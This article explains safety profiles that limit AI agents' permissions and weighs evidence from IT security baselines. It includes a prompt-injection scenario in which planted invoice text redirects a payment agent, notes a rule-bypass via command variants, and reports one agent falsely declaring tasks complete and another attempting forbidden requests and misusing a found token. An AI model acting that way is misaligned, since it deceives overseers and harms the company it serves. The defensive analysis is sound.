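# Ready-made safety profiles for AI agents and the risk of box-ticking compliance

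## What a ready-made agent profile is

A ready-made agent profile is a set of rules and settings that limits which files an AI agent may read, which programs it may run, where it may send information and how much it may spend. A software vendor, standards body or open-source project writes the profile for many users, and an organisation loads it instead of writing its own. The idea comes from computer security, where administrators have applied published checklists of settings to operating systems and other software for more than twenty years. Supporters expect profiles to protect organisations that would otherwise set no limits, while critics expect them to produce evidence of compliance that has little to do with the agent's job.

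### Agents, tool calls and permissions

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mailbox, a payment system or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines an agent in much the same way, as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools. It says "super intelligence agents" because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, calls the software around the model the harness.

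A tool call is one action that this software carries out at the agent's request. The model receives a task and a list of tools, then produces a short structured request that names a tool and fills in details such as which invoice to open. The harness checks the request, runs it and returns the result to the model, which then produces another request or a final answer. The model itself produces only text. The harness opens files or moves money when it acts on a request, and an organisation can place a rule at that step.

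At that step the software can allow the call, ask a person about it or refuse it. Anthropic documents how these options work in its coding agent, Claude Code. An allow rule lets the call run without asking anyone. An ask rule produces a permission prompt, which shows a person the command and a short description. The person can approve it once, approve similar commands from then on, or refuse. A deny rule blocks the call. When several rules match one call, deny takes precedence over ask, and ask over allow, however specific each rule is. So a company that denies all payments cannot make an exception for payments under €100 by adding an allow rule.

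The harness enforces these rules whatever the model produces. A written instruction such as "never pay a new supplier" only influences what the model attempts, and nothing stops the call if the model tries to make the payment anyway.

Rules can also miss variants of the commands they block. A Claude Code rule that refuses `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server, does not catch the same command written as `git -C . push`, and Anthropic warns users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary. Firmer enforcement needs a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the operating system blocks access to files and networks. Barbaste and colleagues found that some of the largest agents in their sample include no such sandbox, so the same "deny" rule can be enforced by the operating system in one product and only by matching text in another. This matters because NIST, NSA and CISA advise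 organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

### An accounts-payable agent and its stock profile

A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle supplier bills. The agent reads emails and invoices from suppliers, updates the ledger, and can send payments. The ledger also holds each supplier's bank details. The company has loaded a ready-made profile with ten settings, written for office agents of all kinds.

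| Setting | What it governs | Stock value |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox read | Reading incoming email and attachments | Allow |
| Invoice folder read | Opening stored invoices | Allow |
| Ledger write | Adding or changing entries and supplier records | Allow |
| Payments | Sending money from the company's account | Ask |
| Outgoing email | Sending messages to anyone | Ask |
| Web access | Opening web pages | Allow |
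| Shell | Running typed commands on the computer | Deny |
| Stored passwords | Reading saved passwords and access keys | Deny |
| Logging | Keeping a record of every tool call | On |
| Action limit | Number of tool calls in one task | 50 |

The agent opens a supplier's email, finds the invoice and enters the amount in the ledger without supervision. When it requests the payment, a clerk sees the supplier's name and the sum, and approves or refuses it. The harness blocks any shell command and stops the task after fifty calls.

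The profile's author knew nothing about this company's suppliers or how its clerks check a bill. NIST, NSA and CISA list unauthorised financial transactions among the incidents that agents could cause, and they recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires. The web setting allows more access than that, because this agent can do its whole job with the mailbox, the invoice folder, the ledger and the payment system.

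### Defaults, baselines, tailoring and compliance

A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. Every product has defaults, and they often favour convenience. *National Checklist Program for IT Products*, a NIST guide (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026), points out that makers may leave restrictive settings switched off so that a product works for as many users as possible. Loading a profile replaces many defaults at once with the profile's values. These become the new defaults, so the action limit stays at 50 until someone changes it.

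A baseline is a minimum set of controls or settings that an authority recommends or requires for a whole class of systems. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact US federal systems. An agency rates the harm that would follow if information leaked, was tampered with or became unavailable, and the highest of the three ratings decides which baseline applies. Many controls in these baselines leave values for the organisation to fill in, whereas a profile holds concrete settings that software can load. If the company's finance department required human approval and a log entry for every payment by any agent, that requirement would be a baseline, and the stock profile would satisfy it.

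Tailoring is the documented process of adding, removing or adjusting a baseline's controls to fit one system. NIST expects an organisation to account for every control in the baseline it selected, record why it dropped any, and have responsible officials approve the result. The organisation may also use a compensating control, a different safeguard that gives comparable protection. The same process applies to a profile. For the accounts-payable agent, tailoring might deny web access and require a person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details.

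An overlay is a baseline that someone has already tailored for one kind of system or use and published for others to apply. A good overlay for payment agents would spare each company much of the tailoring. The US government has published little of this kind so far. In 2025, NIST began a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. It plans to produce one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but by late October 2026 the only outline NIST had posted covered predictive AI.

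An exception is a recorded decision not to apply one setting. Suppose the agent has to run longer tasks to clear a backlog of year-end invoices, so the finance director raises the action limit from 50 to 200 for January. The company's rule is still 50, and the record shows who raised the limit, why and until when. Quinn and Heiserman recommend reviewing the risk, then writing down the reason for every such deviation and its effect.

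Compliance means meeting the stated requirements of a profile, standard or law, whether or not risk falls. The company complies with the stock profile when its ten settings match the published ones, but confirming even that takes more than reading a file. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent setups in public code repositories, distinguishes between a line in the settings file, what that line means in a particular product, and what happens when an agent runs. The study scanned the files and used product documentation to help establish the meaning, but did not measure running agents. An auditor who inspects only the accounts-payable agent's settings file also can't tell whether the settings are in force. Proof that all ten are in force would still not show whether they prevent a fraudulent payment.

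### From security checklists to agent settings files

The agent profile descends directly from the security configuration checklist, a document or script that sets up a product securely for a given environment and verifies the result. Administrators also call it a benchmark, a baseline or a hardening guide, where hardening means removing functions and access that an attacker could use. Well-known examples include the CIS Benchmarks from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. NIST runs a national programme for such checklists to meet the requirements of a 2002 law on cybersecurity research. Checklists typically cover operating systems, browsers and email programs, and the guide that Quinn and Heiserman revised in May 2026 also covers AI systems. Makers of agents have independently developed similar files. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight agents across one quarter of 2026 and found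 that rules about behaviour were moving from the model's prose instructions into configuration. Several products now ship preset modes that range from read-only to approving everything. Anthropic publishes sample settings for its agent as starting points for users to adjust. These list allowed and refused calls, much as an older checklist lists services to switch off.

### Why organisations want profiles

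Writing good rules from scratch is hard. Quinn and Heiserman call choosing reasonable security settings for ordinary software arduous and time-consuming, even for experienced administrators. Agent rules add further ways to go wrong, and Kapner and colleagues found one in their own work. Their scanner treated a broad permission for the file-search command `find` as permission to run any program, because `find` can launch other commands. A second program, which they wrote to check the scanner, made the same mistake. Claude Code in fact withholds automatic approval from that use of `find`, and the correction removed 62 findings from the study. Specialists misread this rule despite two separate checks, so an accounts department will struggle to write a set of its own.

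Many people appear not to set limits on their agents' permissions. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Fewer than 1% declared any limit on permissions, compared with 33% of the files that define automated jobs on GitHub. Madatha treats this figure as indicative only, because the program that detected the declarations was fragile and found just 31 genuine cases. Many of the files also hold prose instructions, and a project may set its permissions elsewhere. The evidence of copying is firmer. Exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories made up 10.1% of the files, and in three-quarters of the matching pairs the two files came from different organisations.

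So people already take ready-made rules from strangers, often with no record of the version or of who checked it. A published profile with a named maintainer would improve on that. Rules that people write themselves can be very loose. By the June 2026 figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules permit almost anything. Setups that people publish for others look more careful on this point. Kapner and colleagues found broad permission to run commands in 67 of 2,660 such setups (2.5%), although 15.4% had some security exposure, most often an outside tool with no fixed version. Their sample favours repositories that advertise agent tools, and it cannot be taken to represent the private settings of ordinary companies.

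Large organisations also want profiles so that they can apply the same rules to every agent. Microsoft's *Create and Apply Governance Templates for Agent Publishing and Activation* describes bundles of policies that administrators attach to an agent when they approve it. Microsoft says that without these templates, every approval becomes a separate negotiation, so one agent gets full access to the company's document sites and no audit log, another gets strict controls because a different administrator reviewed it, and attackers target the less protected one. Microsoft supplies the templates and gives no figures on how often this happens, but the problem is plausible wherever several people approve agents. Anthropic offers a related tool, a settings file that an organisation can install to make the software ignore individual users' permission rules.

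### Raising the floor or stopping at the label

Two claims about profiles follow from these motives. The first is that a profile gives basic safeguards to people who would otherwise set none. The second is that the name "safety profile" encourages people who load one to assume the agent is safe and look no further.

Quinn and Heiserman write that checklists provide a base level of protection against common threats and let smaller organisations apply recommended settings. They also write that no checklist makes a system completely secure, and that each organisation should treat one as a starting point and tailor it. Choosing stricter settings does not remove the need for tailoring, since a civilian office that adopts a military checklist unchanged may suffer unintended consequences.

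Organisations can be tempted to skip the tailoring because they have evidence of compliance as soon as they apply the settings. The two authors list such evidence among the benefits of checklists, along with a lower chance of public embarrassment. Researchers who study organisations call it symbolic adoption when a practice brings approval but daily work stays unchanged. The organisations with the most to gain from a ready-made baseline are often the least able to tailor it. The federal baselines assume an organisation has the structure and resources to implement them, which NIST acknowledges small businesses and municipalities may lack.

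Both claims can hold for the accounts-payable agent's ten settings. Suppose a stranger emails an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to run a shell command and send back the company's saved passwords. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. The attack could succeed if every tool were open, but under the stock profile the harness blocks both the command and access to the passwords, and logs the attempt.

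Now suppose the planted text looks like a notice from a regular supplier saying its bank account has changed. The profile allows ledger writes, so the agent updates the supplier's record without asking anyone for approval. A week later the supplier's genuine invoice arrives. The clerk gets a payment prompt with a familiar name and the expected amount, approves it, and the money goes to the fraudster. All ten settings worked as their author intended, and an auditor who compared them with the published profile would find no discrepancies.

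Whether the profile did harm in that second case depends on what the company would have done without it. A firm with no security staff would probably have left every tool open, so the bank-details fraud would have worked anyway. Another firm's finance team might have planned to check the agent's permissions line by line, then dropped the plan because a profile was already in place. That firm would have lost the review most likely to catch the problem.

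## Whether to start from a ready-made baseline: the record in ordinary IT

The record in ordinary IT supports starting from a ready-made baseline. It is the longest record of how organisations fare with and without one, and insurers hold data on which organisations later suffered attacks. The record is much weaker evidence of how many incidents a baseline prevents, because companies that choose one tend to be more careful already, and the available studies rarely separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of that care.

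### How a CIS Benchmark works

A CIS Benchmark is a long document of recommended settings for one product, such as a version of Windows or Ubuntu Linux. The Center for Internet Security brings together volunteers who know the product, including administrators, auditors and consultants. They draft recommendations, test them and discuss them until they agree. After publication, other users can propose changes for the volunteers to consider in later versions. The volunteers rely on expert judgement and don't have to show that a setting has prevented incidents before they include it.

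The Center sorts the recommendations into two main profiles. Level 1 holds settings that should clearly improve security without making the product much less useful. Level 2 adds stricter settings for places where security matters most, which may disable features or slow the machine. In the Linux benchmarks, for example, most rules for detailed audit logging are in Level 2.

One Level 1 recommendation for Ubuntu Linux is to block remote logins as root, the account that can do anything on the machine. The rationale is that administrators then have to log in under their own names before raising their privileges, which leaves a record of who did what. To check the setting, administrators run `sshd -T`, which prints the remote-login service's settings, and look for the line `permitrootlogin no`. To fix it, they write `PermitRootLogin no` in the service's configuration file. The entry also lists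 the default, which lets root log in with a cryptographic key but not with a password.

Because the entry includes a rationale, a company can disagree with it sensibly. If its backup system logs in to every server as root, the company can see what it gives up by keeping that login, and can either record an exception or give the backup system its own account. However, the check only reads the configuration files on disk, so if an administrator edits the file and forgets to reload the service, the server passes but still accepts root logins.

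Software can run hundreds of these checks and turn the results into a score. This is equally useful to an administrator looking for mistakes and a company that only wants a number to show its auditor.

### Counting attack techniques

The Center's own evidence for its advice is the *Community Defense Model*, whose second version appeared in 2021. It concerns the CIS Controls, 153 broader practices that the Center calls safeguards, and covers the Benchmarks only indirectly. The Center's analysts began with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used. They picked five common types of attack from industry reports, listed the techniques each involves, and worked out which safeguards defend against each technique.

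By their count, the 56 basic safeguards that the Center recommends to every organisation defend against 78% of the techniques used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The full list defends against 92%. They also found that maintaining a secure configuration process is important against all five types of attack. This links the model to the Benchmarks, because a benchmark supplies the settings for such a process.

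The 78% is a share of techniques, so the number of ransomware attacks could fall by much more or much less. Attackers use some techniques far more than others, and they can switch to one that the safeguards miss. The analysts also assumed that organisations implement each safeguard properly. But an attack usually needs several techniques in a row, so blocking one of them may be enough to stop it. Organisations can use a model of this kind to find gaps in their defences, but researchers have to count incidents to learn whether they fall.

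### Hardening and insurance claims

Insurance data come closer to that. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matches organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divides the share of firms answering "no" that had a cyber event by the share of firms answering "yes" that had one. A factor of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have had an event. The events include incidents that firms reported to their insurer without receiving a payout.

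| Questionnaire item | Factor | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools enforce and redeploy configuration settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Practice phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
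| Multi-factor authentication for remote, administrator and sensitive access | 1.44 | Not given |

The top item, which Marsh McLennan files under hardening, was whether a firm's configuration tools "enforce and redeploy configuration settings to systems". Its 5.58 therefore doesn't measure the value of adopting a benchmark, since a firm could download every CIS Benchmark and still have to answer no, or answer yes while enforcing settings it wrote itself. In the root-login example, such a tool would restore the approved setting after somebody changed it. This counters drift, the gap that opens over time between the approved settings and those in force.

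The size of the factor also needs careful interpretation, because only 4% of firms lacked the tooling. Across all firms, 9.6% had an event. If both figures cover the same firms, the event rate works out to about 8% with the tooling and 45% without it. A firm without something so common probably lags in other ways too, and the analysts tested each control alone, without adjusting for the rest. They warn readers not to multiply the factors together.

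The report's results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, show that such comparisons can mislead. The factor for requiring it on administrator accounts was 0.85, meaning that firms that required it had slightly more events than firms that didn't. A second login step is unlikely to cause break-ins, so the firms that required it may have been larger or more attractive to attackers, or the difference may have been chance. Similar distortions could have pushed the hardening factor up or down, and the report gives no margin of error.

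Marsh McLennan repeated the analysis in 2025, but two versions of its press release differ on hardening. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the version on the company's website, ranks incident planning fifth among the most effective controls and lists network hardening among the four above it. The copy distributed through Business Wire ranks incident planning fourth and omits hardening. The company's own page is the better authority, so hardening apparently stayed near the top, although the release gives no factor for it. Computer Weekly cautions that too much changed between the two analyses for a direct comparison.

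By 2025 most firms had the main controls. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of firms using endpoint detection and response (software that monitors computers for signs of attack and responds to them) rose from 82% to 91% in two years. The share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, though firms with a target may not always meet it.

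Marsh McLennan reported that each additional 25% of workstations and laptops a firm covered with endpoint detection was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. The software also appeared to work best when firms set it to block attacks, according to Insurance Portal's account of the findings. Nearly every firm now has the software, so an insurer that asks only whether a firm has it learns very little.

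### How a control is implemented

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), the broadest review of this evidence, reaches a similar conclusion. It covers 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia, that compared security measures with what happened to real organisations. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables, but the studies measured such different things that they could not pool the numbers. Instead, they looked for security measures that repeatedly ranked near the top within individual studies.

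Managing the attack surface, meaning the points at which an attacker could get in, came first, and speed of patching came second. Marsh McLennan's 2023 analysis is one of the 18 studies in the review, and Woods and Seymour rely on its figure of 5.58 for their finding on hardening, so the review does not independently confirm that figure. They also describe the item as a general question about hardening techniques, leaving out the detail about tools that reapply settings. Other studies in the review support the wider point. For example, the number of network ports that Fortune 500 companies left open to the internet predicted several signs of compromise.

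No setting will remove the exposure that comes from a company's size. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A large company with excellent settings may therefore suffer more incidents than a small careless one, and a comparison that ignores size will make the settings look useless.

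Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Their two leading measures both describe continuing work, which buying a product or adopting a document does not replace. Somebody has to apply patches quickly every month and notice when a new server exposes a service that nobody needs.

They also argue that governments are unlikely to reduce risk by mandating specific controls, such as patching every flaw within a fixed number of days. Attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, so firms would waste most of the effort. Limiting the mandate to severe flaws would help less than expected, because the usual measure of severity is flawed. The authors prefer public information that helps administrators decide what to do first, such as the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

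The finding about implementation is well supported, but the argument about mandates goes beyond the data. The selected studies cover controls, procedures and technologies, so they cannot show what happens when a government orders firms to adopt one. A mandate might still help firms that would otherwise do nothing. It could also differ from the patching rule. Governments have prescribed specific settings, as the United States did for federal Windows desktops in 2007. A regulator could also require the enforcement tools in Marsh McLennan's question and let each firm choose its settings.

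Woods and Seymour acknowledge that their review has limits. Most of the studies found correlations, and none was a randomised trial. Researchers also tend to study what they can scan from outside, such as web and mail servers, so controls inside the organisation get less attention. Many of the reports come from companies with something to sell. Woods and Seymour take some comfort from the results, since an IT team can carry out the measures that did best using free public guidance.

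### Multi-factor authentication on accounts and across organisations

Multi-factor authentication is the clearest example of the gap between having a control and implementing it well. In a Microsoft study cited by Woods and Seymour, it cut the risk of compromise for an individual account by 99%. But in Marsh McLennan's data, even firms that required it for remote access, administrators and sensitive data had events only 1.44 times less often than other firms. By Woods and Seymour's count, that made it the weakest of the controls Marsh McLennan tested.

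Both figures can be right, because an organisation has many accounts and an attacker may need only one. Suppose a company has 500 accounts, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. Without multi-factor authentication, the chance that attackers take over at least one account is about 99%. If multi-factor authentication covers all 500 and cuts the risk to each by 99%, the chance falls to about 5%. If the company misses 50 accounts, the chance is about 42%, more than eight times as high as with full coverage. It would be higher still if attackers looked for the unprotected accounts.

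Insurers also count claims that have nothing to do with logins, such as when an intruder exploits an unpatched server. The Microsoft researchers did not count such cases.

Woods and Seymour offer uneven roll-out as one explanation for the contrast. Another is that Marsh McLennan's clients may be large organisations that face more capable attackers. A Google study in their review gives this some support, since a login check on the user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. Microsoft and Google were also testing protections for their own accounts, and a company is less likely to publish a study in which its product fails.

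Another result in the review shows why every comparison of this kind needs caution. Ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of cases, compared with 81% for those without it. A second login step does not help anyone restore locked files, so the likelier explanation is that organisations which had set it up were better run in general and had also prepared for recovery.

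### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials comes closest to a national trial of a ready-made baseline. The UK government launched the scheme in 2014 around five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Suppliers need a certificate for certain government contracts. The evidence for the scheme comes from a paper assessment, a study of past breaches, a survey and insurance figures.

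#### The 98.5% figure

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) assessed the five controls on paper. The team drew 200 software flaws at random from the 10,488 published over two years and examined the networks of four small firms. Two researchers independently judged whether each flaw applied to each firm and whether the controls would have mitigated it. Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and did not mitigate the other two.

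The full and partial cases add up to 98.5%, but in 38 of the 40 partial cases the firm would have stayed exposed until a software or hardware maker released a patch. The government's later evaluation gives a figure of 99% "mitigated", citing the technical report behind the same assessment, *Cyber security controls effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015). The evaluation's summary does not separate full from partial protection.

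Firms' own choice to certify doesn't bias this result, because Such and colleagues judged the same four firms with the controls in place instead of comparing firms that had chosen certification with firms that had not. The four firms were real businesses whose staff the researchers interviewed and whose configurations they reviewed, although Woods and Seymour describe them as hypothetical. Only the adoption of the controls was hypothetical. The researchers assumed nearly perfect adherence, including prompt patching, which many firms don't achieve. They also sampled flaws at random, whereas attackers choose profitable ones. The study did not cover phishing or dishonest employees.

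#### Reconstructing real breaches

For *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) obtained incident reports from a security company, drew each of 45 breaches as a tree of causes, and marked the points where a control could have stopped it. In one ransomware case, the report did not establish whether the intruders got in through a phishing email or an unpatched flaw. The researchers marked malware protection and security updates as possible barriers at that stage. Later in the attack, they judged, access control could have stopped the malware from creating its own user accounts.

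They concluded that the five controls could have stopped most of the attacks early on. Once attackers were inside, organisations often needed measures the scheme leaves out, such as backups, staff training and logging. Patching was also less prominent than in earlier assessments. This is unsurprising because Such and colleagues had sampled software flaws, for which patching is the natural fix, while many of the real attacks began with phishing.

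The study shows that the controls address attacks that happen. It cannot show how often the controls succeed, because the sample leaves out firms that avoided a breach. It is also easier to place a control correctly after reading how the attack unfolded.

#### The government's evaluation

The *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024), commissioned by the UK government, surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never held one. Among the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. The evaluation measured confidence, awareness and reported behaviour. It did not try to count successful attacks, on the grounds that attacks may be rare and organisations are reluctant to disclose them.

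Selection bias is a serious problem for such a survey. The evaluators did not match the two groups in detail, and certification bodies helped distribute the questionnaire to their own customers. The holders thought they would probably have adopted the controls anyway. Asked how fully they would have done so on a scale from 1 to 10, they gave average ratings from 8.4 for secure configuration to 9.2 for firewalls. If those ratings are accurate, the scheme could have made little difference to how fully holders adopted the controls.

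The evaluators suspect that the holders described themselves too favourably, and some of the interviews support that. One large company had 500 to 600 machines approaching the end of their supported life, and its representative said that nobody would have been watching them without the scheme. Here the baseline changed what an organisation did, but the survey cannot show how common such cases are.

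#### Fewer insurance claims

The strongest claim for the scheme is based on insurance data. *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), an article by Anne W, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The data came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The UK's cybersecurity minister presented the figure in a speech as proof that the scheme improves security. Pye Tait Consulting quotes an earlier figure from 2022, when certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy.

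Insurance claims are better evidence than confidence, because a claim normally follows a real incident. But Anne W's article gives neither the number of organisations nor the method, and certified firms are an unusual group. About 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The free insurance is open only to organisations with a turnover below £20 million, and certification is especially rare among the smallest, so those that seek it are probably not typical of firms their size. Pye Tait Consulting gives a rate of 0.2% for businesses with fewer than ten staff, against 30.8% for those with 250 or more.

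An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose careful firms make claims at a rate of 2% a year and careless firms at 10%, and the certificate has no effect. If only careful firms get certified, and one in ten uncertified firms is also careful, the rates are 2% for certified firms and 9.2% for the rest. Certified firms would make 78% fewer claims, close to the earlier 80% figure. For this difference alone to produce the 92% figure, with the same mix of firms, careless firms would have to claim about fourteen times as often as careful ones.

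The insurance itself may add to the difference. The free policy covers only £25,000, and some certified firms told Pye Tait Consulting they already had better cover under another policy. If they claimed on that policy, the provider of the free one might never hear of the incident.

However, not every certified firm chose to be careful, since 35% of holders in the same survey said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Comparing those firms' claims before and after certification would give much better evidence than a comparison with the general population. Selection can also make a baseline look less effective than it is, because some of the firms that adopt one are recent victims. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to improve their adherence to the five controls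 afterwards.

The claims data and the breach reconstructions together make it likely that the five controls prevent some common attacks. The true reduction is probably smaller than 92%, but the insurer hasn't released enough information to calculate it.

### What carries over to agents

The case for starting from somebody else's settings applies well to AI agents. A good benchmark draws on the experience of people who have already made the mistakes, and it explains each setting well enough for a newcomer to question it. The Center for Internet Security now offers guidance for AI agents too. A company with an accounts-payable agent will usually do better starting with a stock profile than with a blank file or the product's defaults, provided it treats the profile as a draft.

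The findings on deployment should also apply to agents. If the company installs the profile on nine agents, but an employee connects a tenth to the same mailbox and ledger without the profile, an attacker can send the malicious invoice to the tenth. A company should ask how many of its agents run under the profile and whether anything restores a setting after someone loosens it. Denying the accounts-payable agent the web access it doesn't need also follows the advice to reduce the attack surface.

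Enforcement has a drawback when the profile is wrong. The stock profile lets the agent change suppliers' bank details without approval, which is how the fraudster in the earlier example got paid. Suppose a clerk notices the danger and tightens that permission on one machine. A tool that reapplies the approved settings every night would loosen it again by morning. For the change to last, the company has to correct the approved settings, and Marsh McLennan's factor of 5.58 doesn't measure how often firms do that.

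None of the percentages should be applied to agents. The insurance data mostly concern outsiders who broke into computers, for example through a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. Prompt injection can cause a loss without a break-in, because the agent uses a tool it already has permission to use. Blocking root logins also has much the same effect on every server, whereas the effect of letting an agent write to a ledger depends on what the ledger contains, who can send the agent text and what a clerk checks afterwards.

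Agent profiles are also based on less experience. The volunteers who write a Linux benchmark can draw on decades of running Linux, while Barbaste and colleagues saw the rules of several coding agents change form within a single quarter. A vendor may try to compensate by matching its profile to a list of known agent risks and announcing that it covers nine out of ten. That figure would have the same weakness as the Community Defense Model's 78%, and the list would be based on a shorter history of real attacks.

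Some of an agent's exposure comes from the job itself, just as a hosting company's exposure comes partly from the number of domains it manages. Bills arrive by email, so the accounts-payable agent has to read messages from people outside the company, and some of those messages will be hostile. No baseline can remove that exposure, so the company can only limit what the agent can do after reading a hostile message.

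## Choosing among the profiles offered for agents

The best way to compare agent profiles is to find out what happens when an agent attempts something the profile forbids. Some products block the action in software, while others only instruct the model not to take it. Standards bodies mostly publish guidance, which has no effect on an agent until somebody turns it into settings. Sellers use words such as "template", "policy" and "baseline" for all of these, so a buyer can't tell from the name which kind is on offer.

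### Settings, instructions and guidance

| Type | Who enforces it | What happens when the agent disregards it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Software outside the model | The software refuses the action or asks a person |
| Instructions | Nobody | The action goes ahead unless another control stops it |
| Guidance | The people who turn it into settings | Nothing, until they have done so |

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes how software can enforce settings. Before a tool call runs, the software sends a description of it to a decision service. The service checks the call against every rule for that agent's role and reports pass, fail or not applicable for each. If the profile has no rule on suppliers' bank details, a call to change them produces no failures, so it runs unless the software refuses everything the profile doesn't list.

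Instructions are usually in a text file that the model reads before it starts work, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Few of the security rules in these files have a matching control that enforces them. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and used a language model to pick out 870 security rules and compare them with Claude Code's built-in controls. Two security practitioners checked a sample. About 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths and can't search the code for secrets.

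The share may differ elsewhere, since Yan's method missed about a third of the eligible rules and the files came from search results ranked by relevance. Yan also counted a match whenever a suitable control existed, even if the developer had never turned it on. Developers can write both sentences in the same file and get no indication of which one the software could enforce.

Rewording a rule sometimes makes it easier to enforce. The accounts-payable company might write "never change a supplier's bank details because an email asks you to". No software can enforce that reliably, because it would have to determine why the agent was making the change. The company could instead write "ask a person before changing any supplier's bank details", which software can enforce more easily, provided the ledger handles such changes through a separate tool call.

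### A rules file tested on four coding agents

The most direct comparison of written instructions with enforced limits dates from October 2026, though an error spoiled part of it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave a 278-word rules file to four coding agents, which were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small programs for payments, claims, scheduling and access control, and Dhuri scored the results with tests the agents couldn't see. For comparison, they also worked with no file and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri switched off the agents' permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

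Adding the file changed the scores of three of the agents by less than 2.5 percentage points each, but Codex CLI went from passing 99.0% of the hidden tests to passing 67.7%. The average drop across all matched pairs of runs was 7.7 points, or 1.3 points without Codex CLI.

Two rules in the file conflicted. One required a unique key for any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment, so that a repeated request wouldn't take effect twice. The other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI added the key requirement to operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, so the hidden tests, which never sent a key, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete although its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The agent's own tests had passed, and Dhuri considers its reading of the rule defensible.

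A company that buys a profile made of instructions could change the profile's effect by switching models, even if the text stays the same. When four agents read identical text, one acted on it quite differently from the others.

Dhuri also tempted three of the agents to break rules. In one set of tasks, a service rejected the agent's request, but the documentation mentioned a forbidden route that would have worked. The other sets used a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send away an access token, and an invented software package. For these tasks, the rules file included an extra rule on the relevant temptation. In all but the package tasks, Dhuri put a gate, a simple filter that blocked a fixed list of requests, in front of the service.

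Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked every one.

Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but an error in the script left the gate on whenever an agent had the rules file or no file. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the rules file alone would have prevented any violations. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate. In 7 of those 45 runs, the forbidden requests reached the service, which refused three of them.

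There is some evidence that instructions can change agents' behaviour. In all five runs of the destructive-shortcut tasks without the rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, no such token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt to use one. Five runs are too few to be conclusive, but Dhuri cites a larger effect from Xu and Wu, who gave agents outdated instruction files and found that adding a single sentence raised the share of choices that followed the project's actual code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

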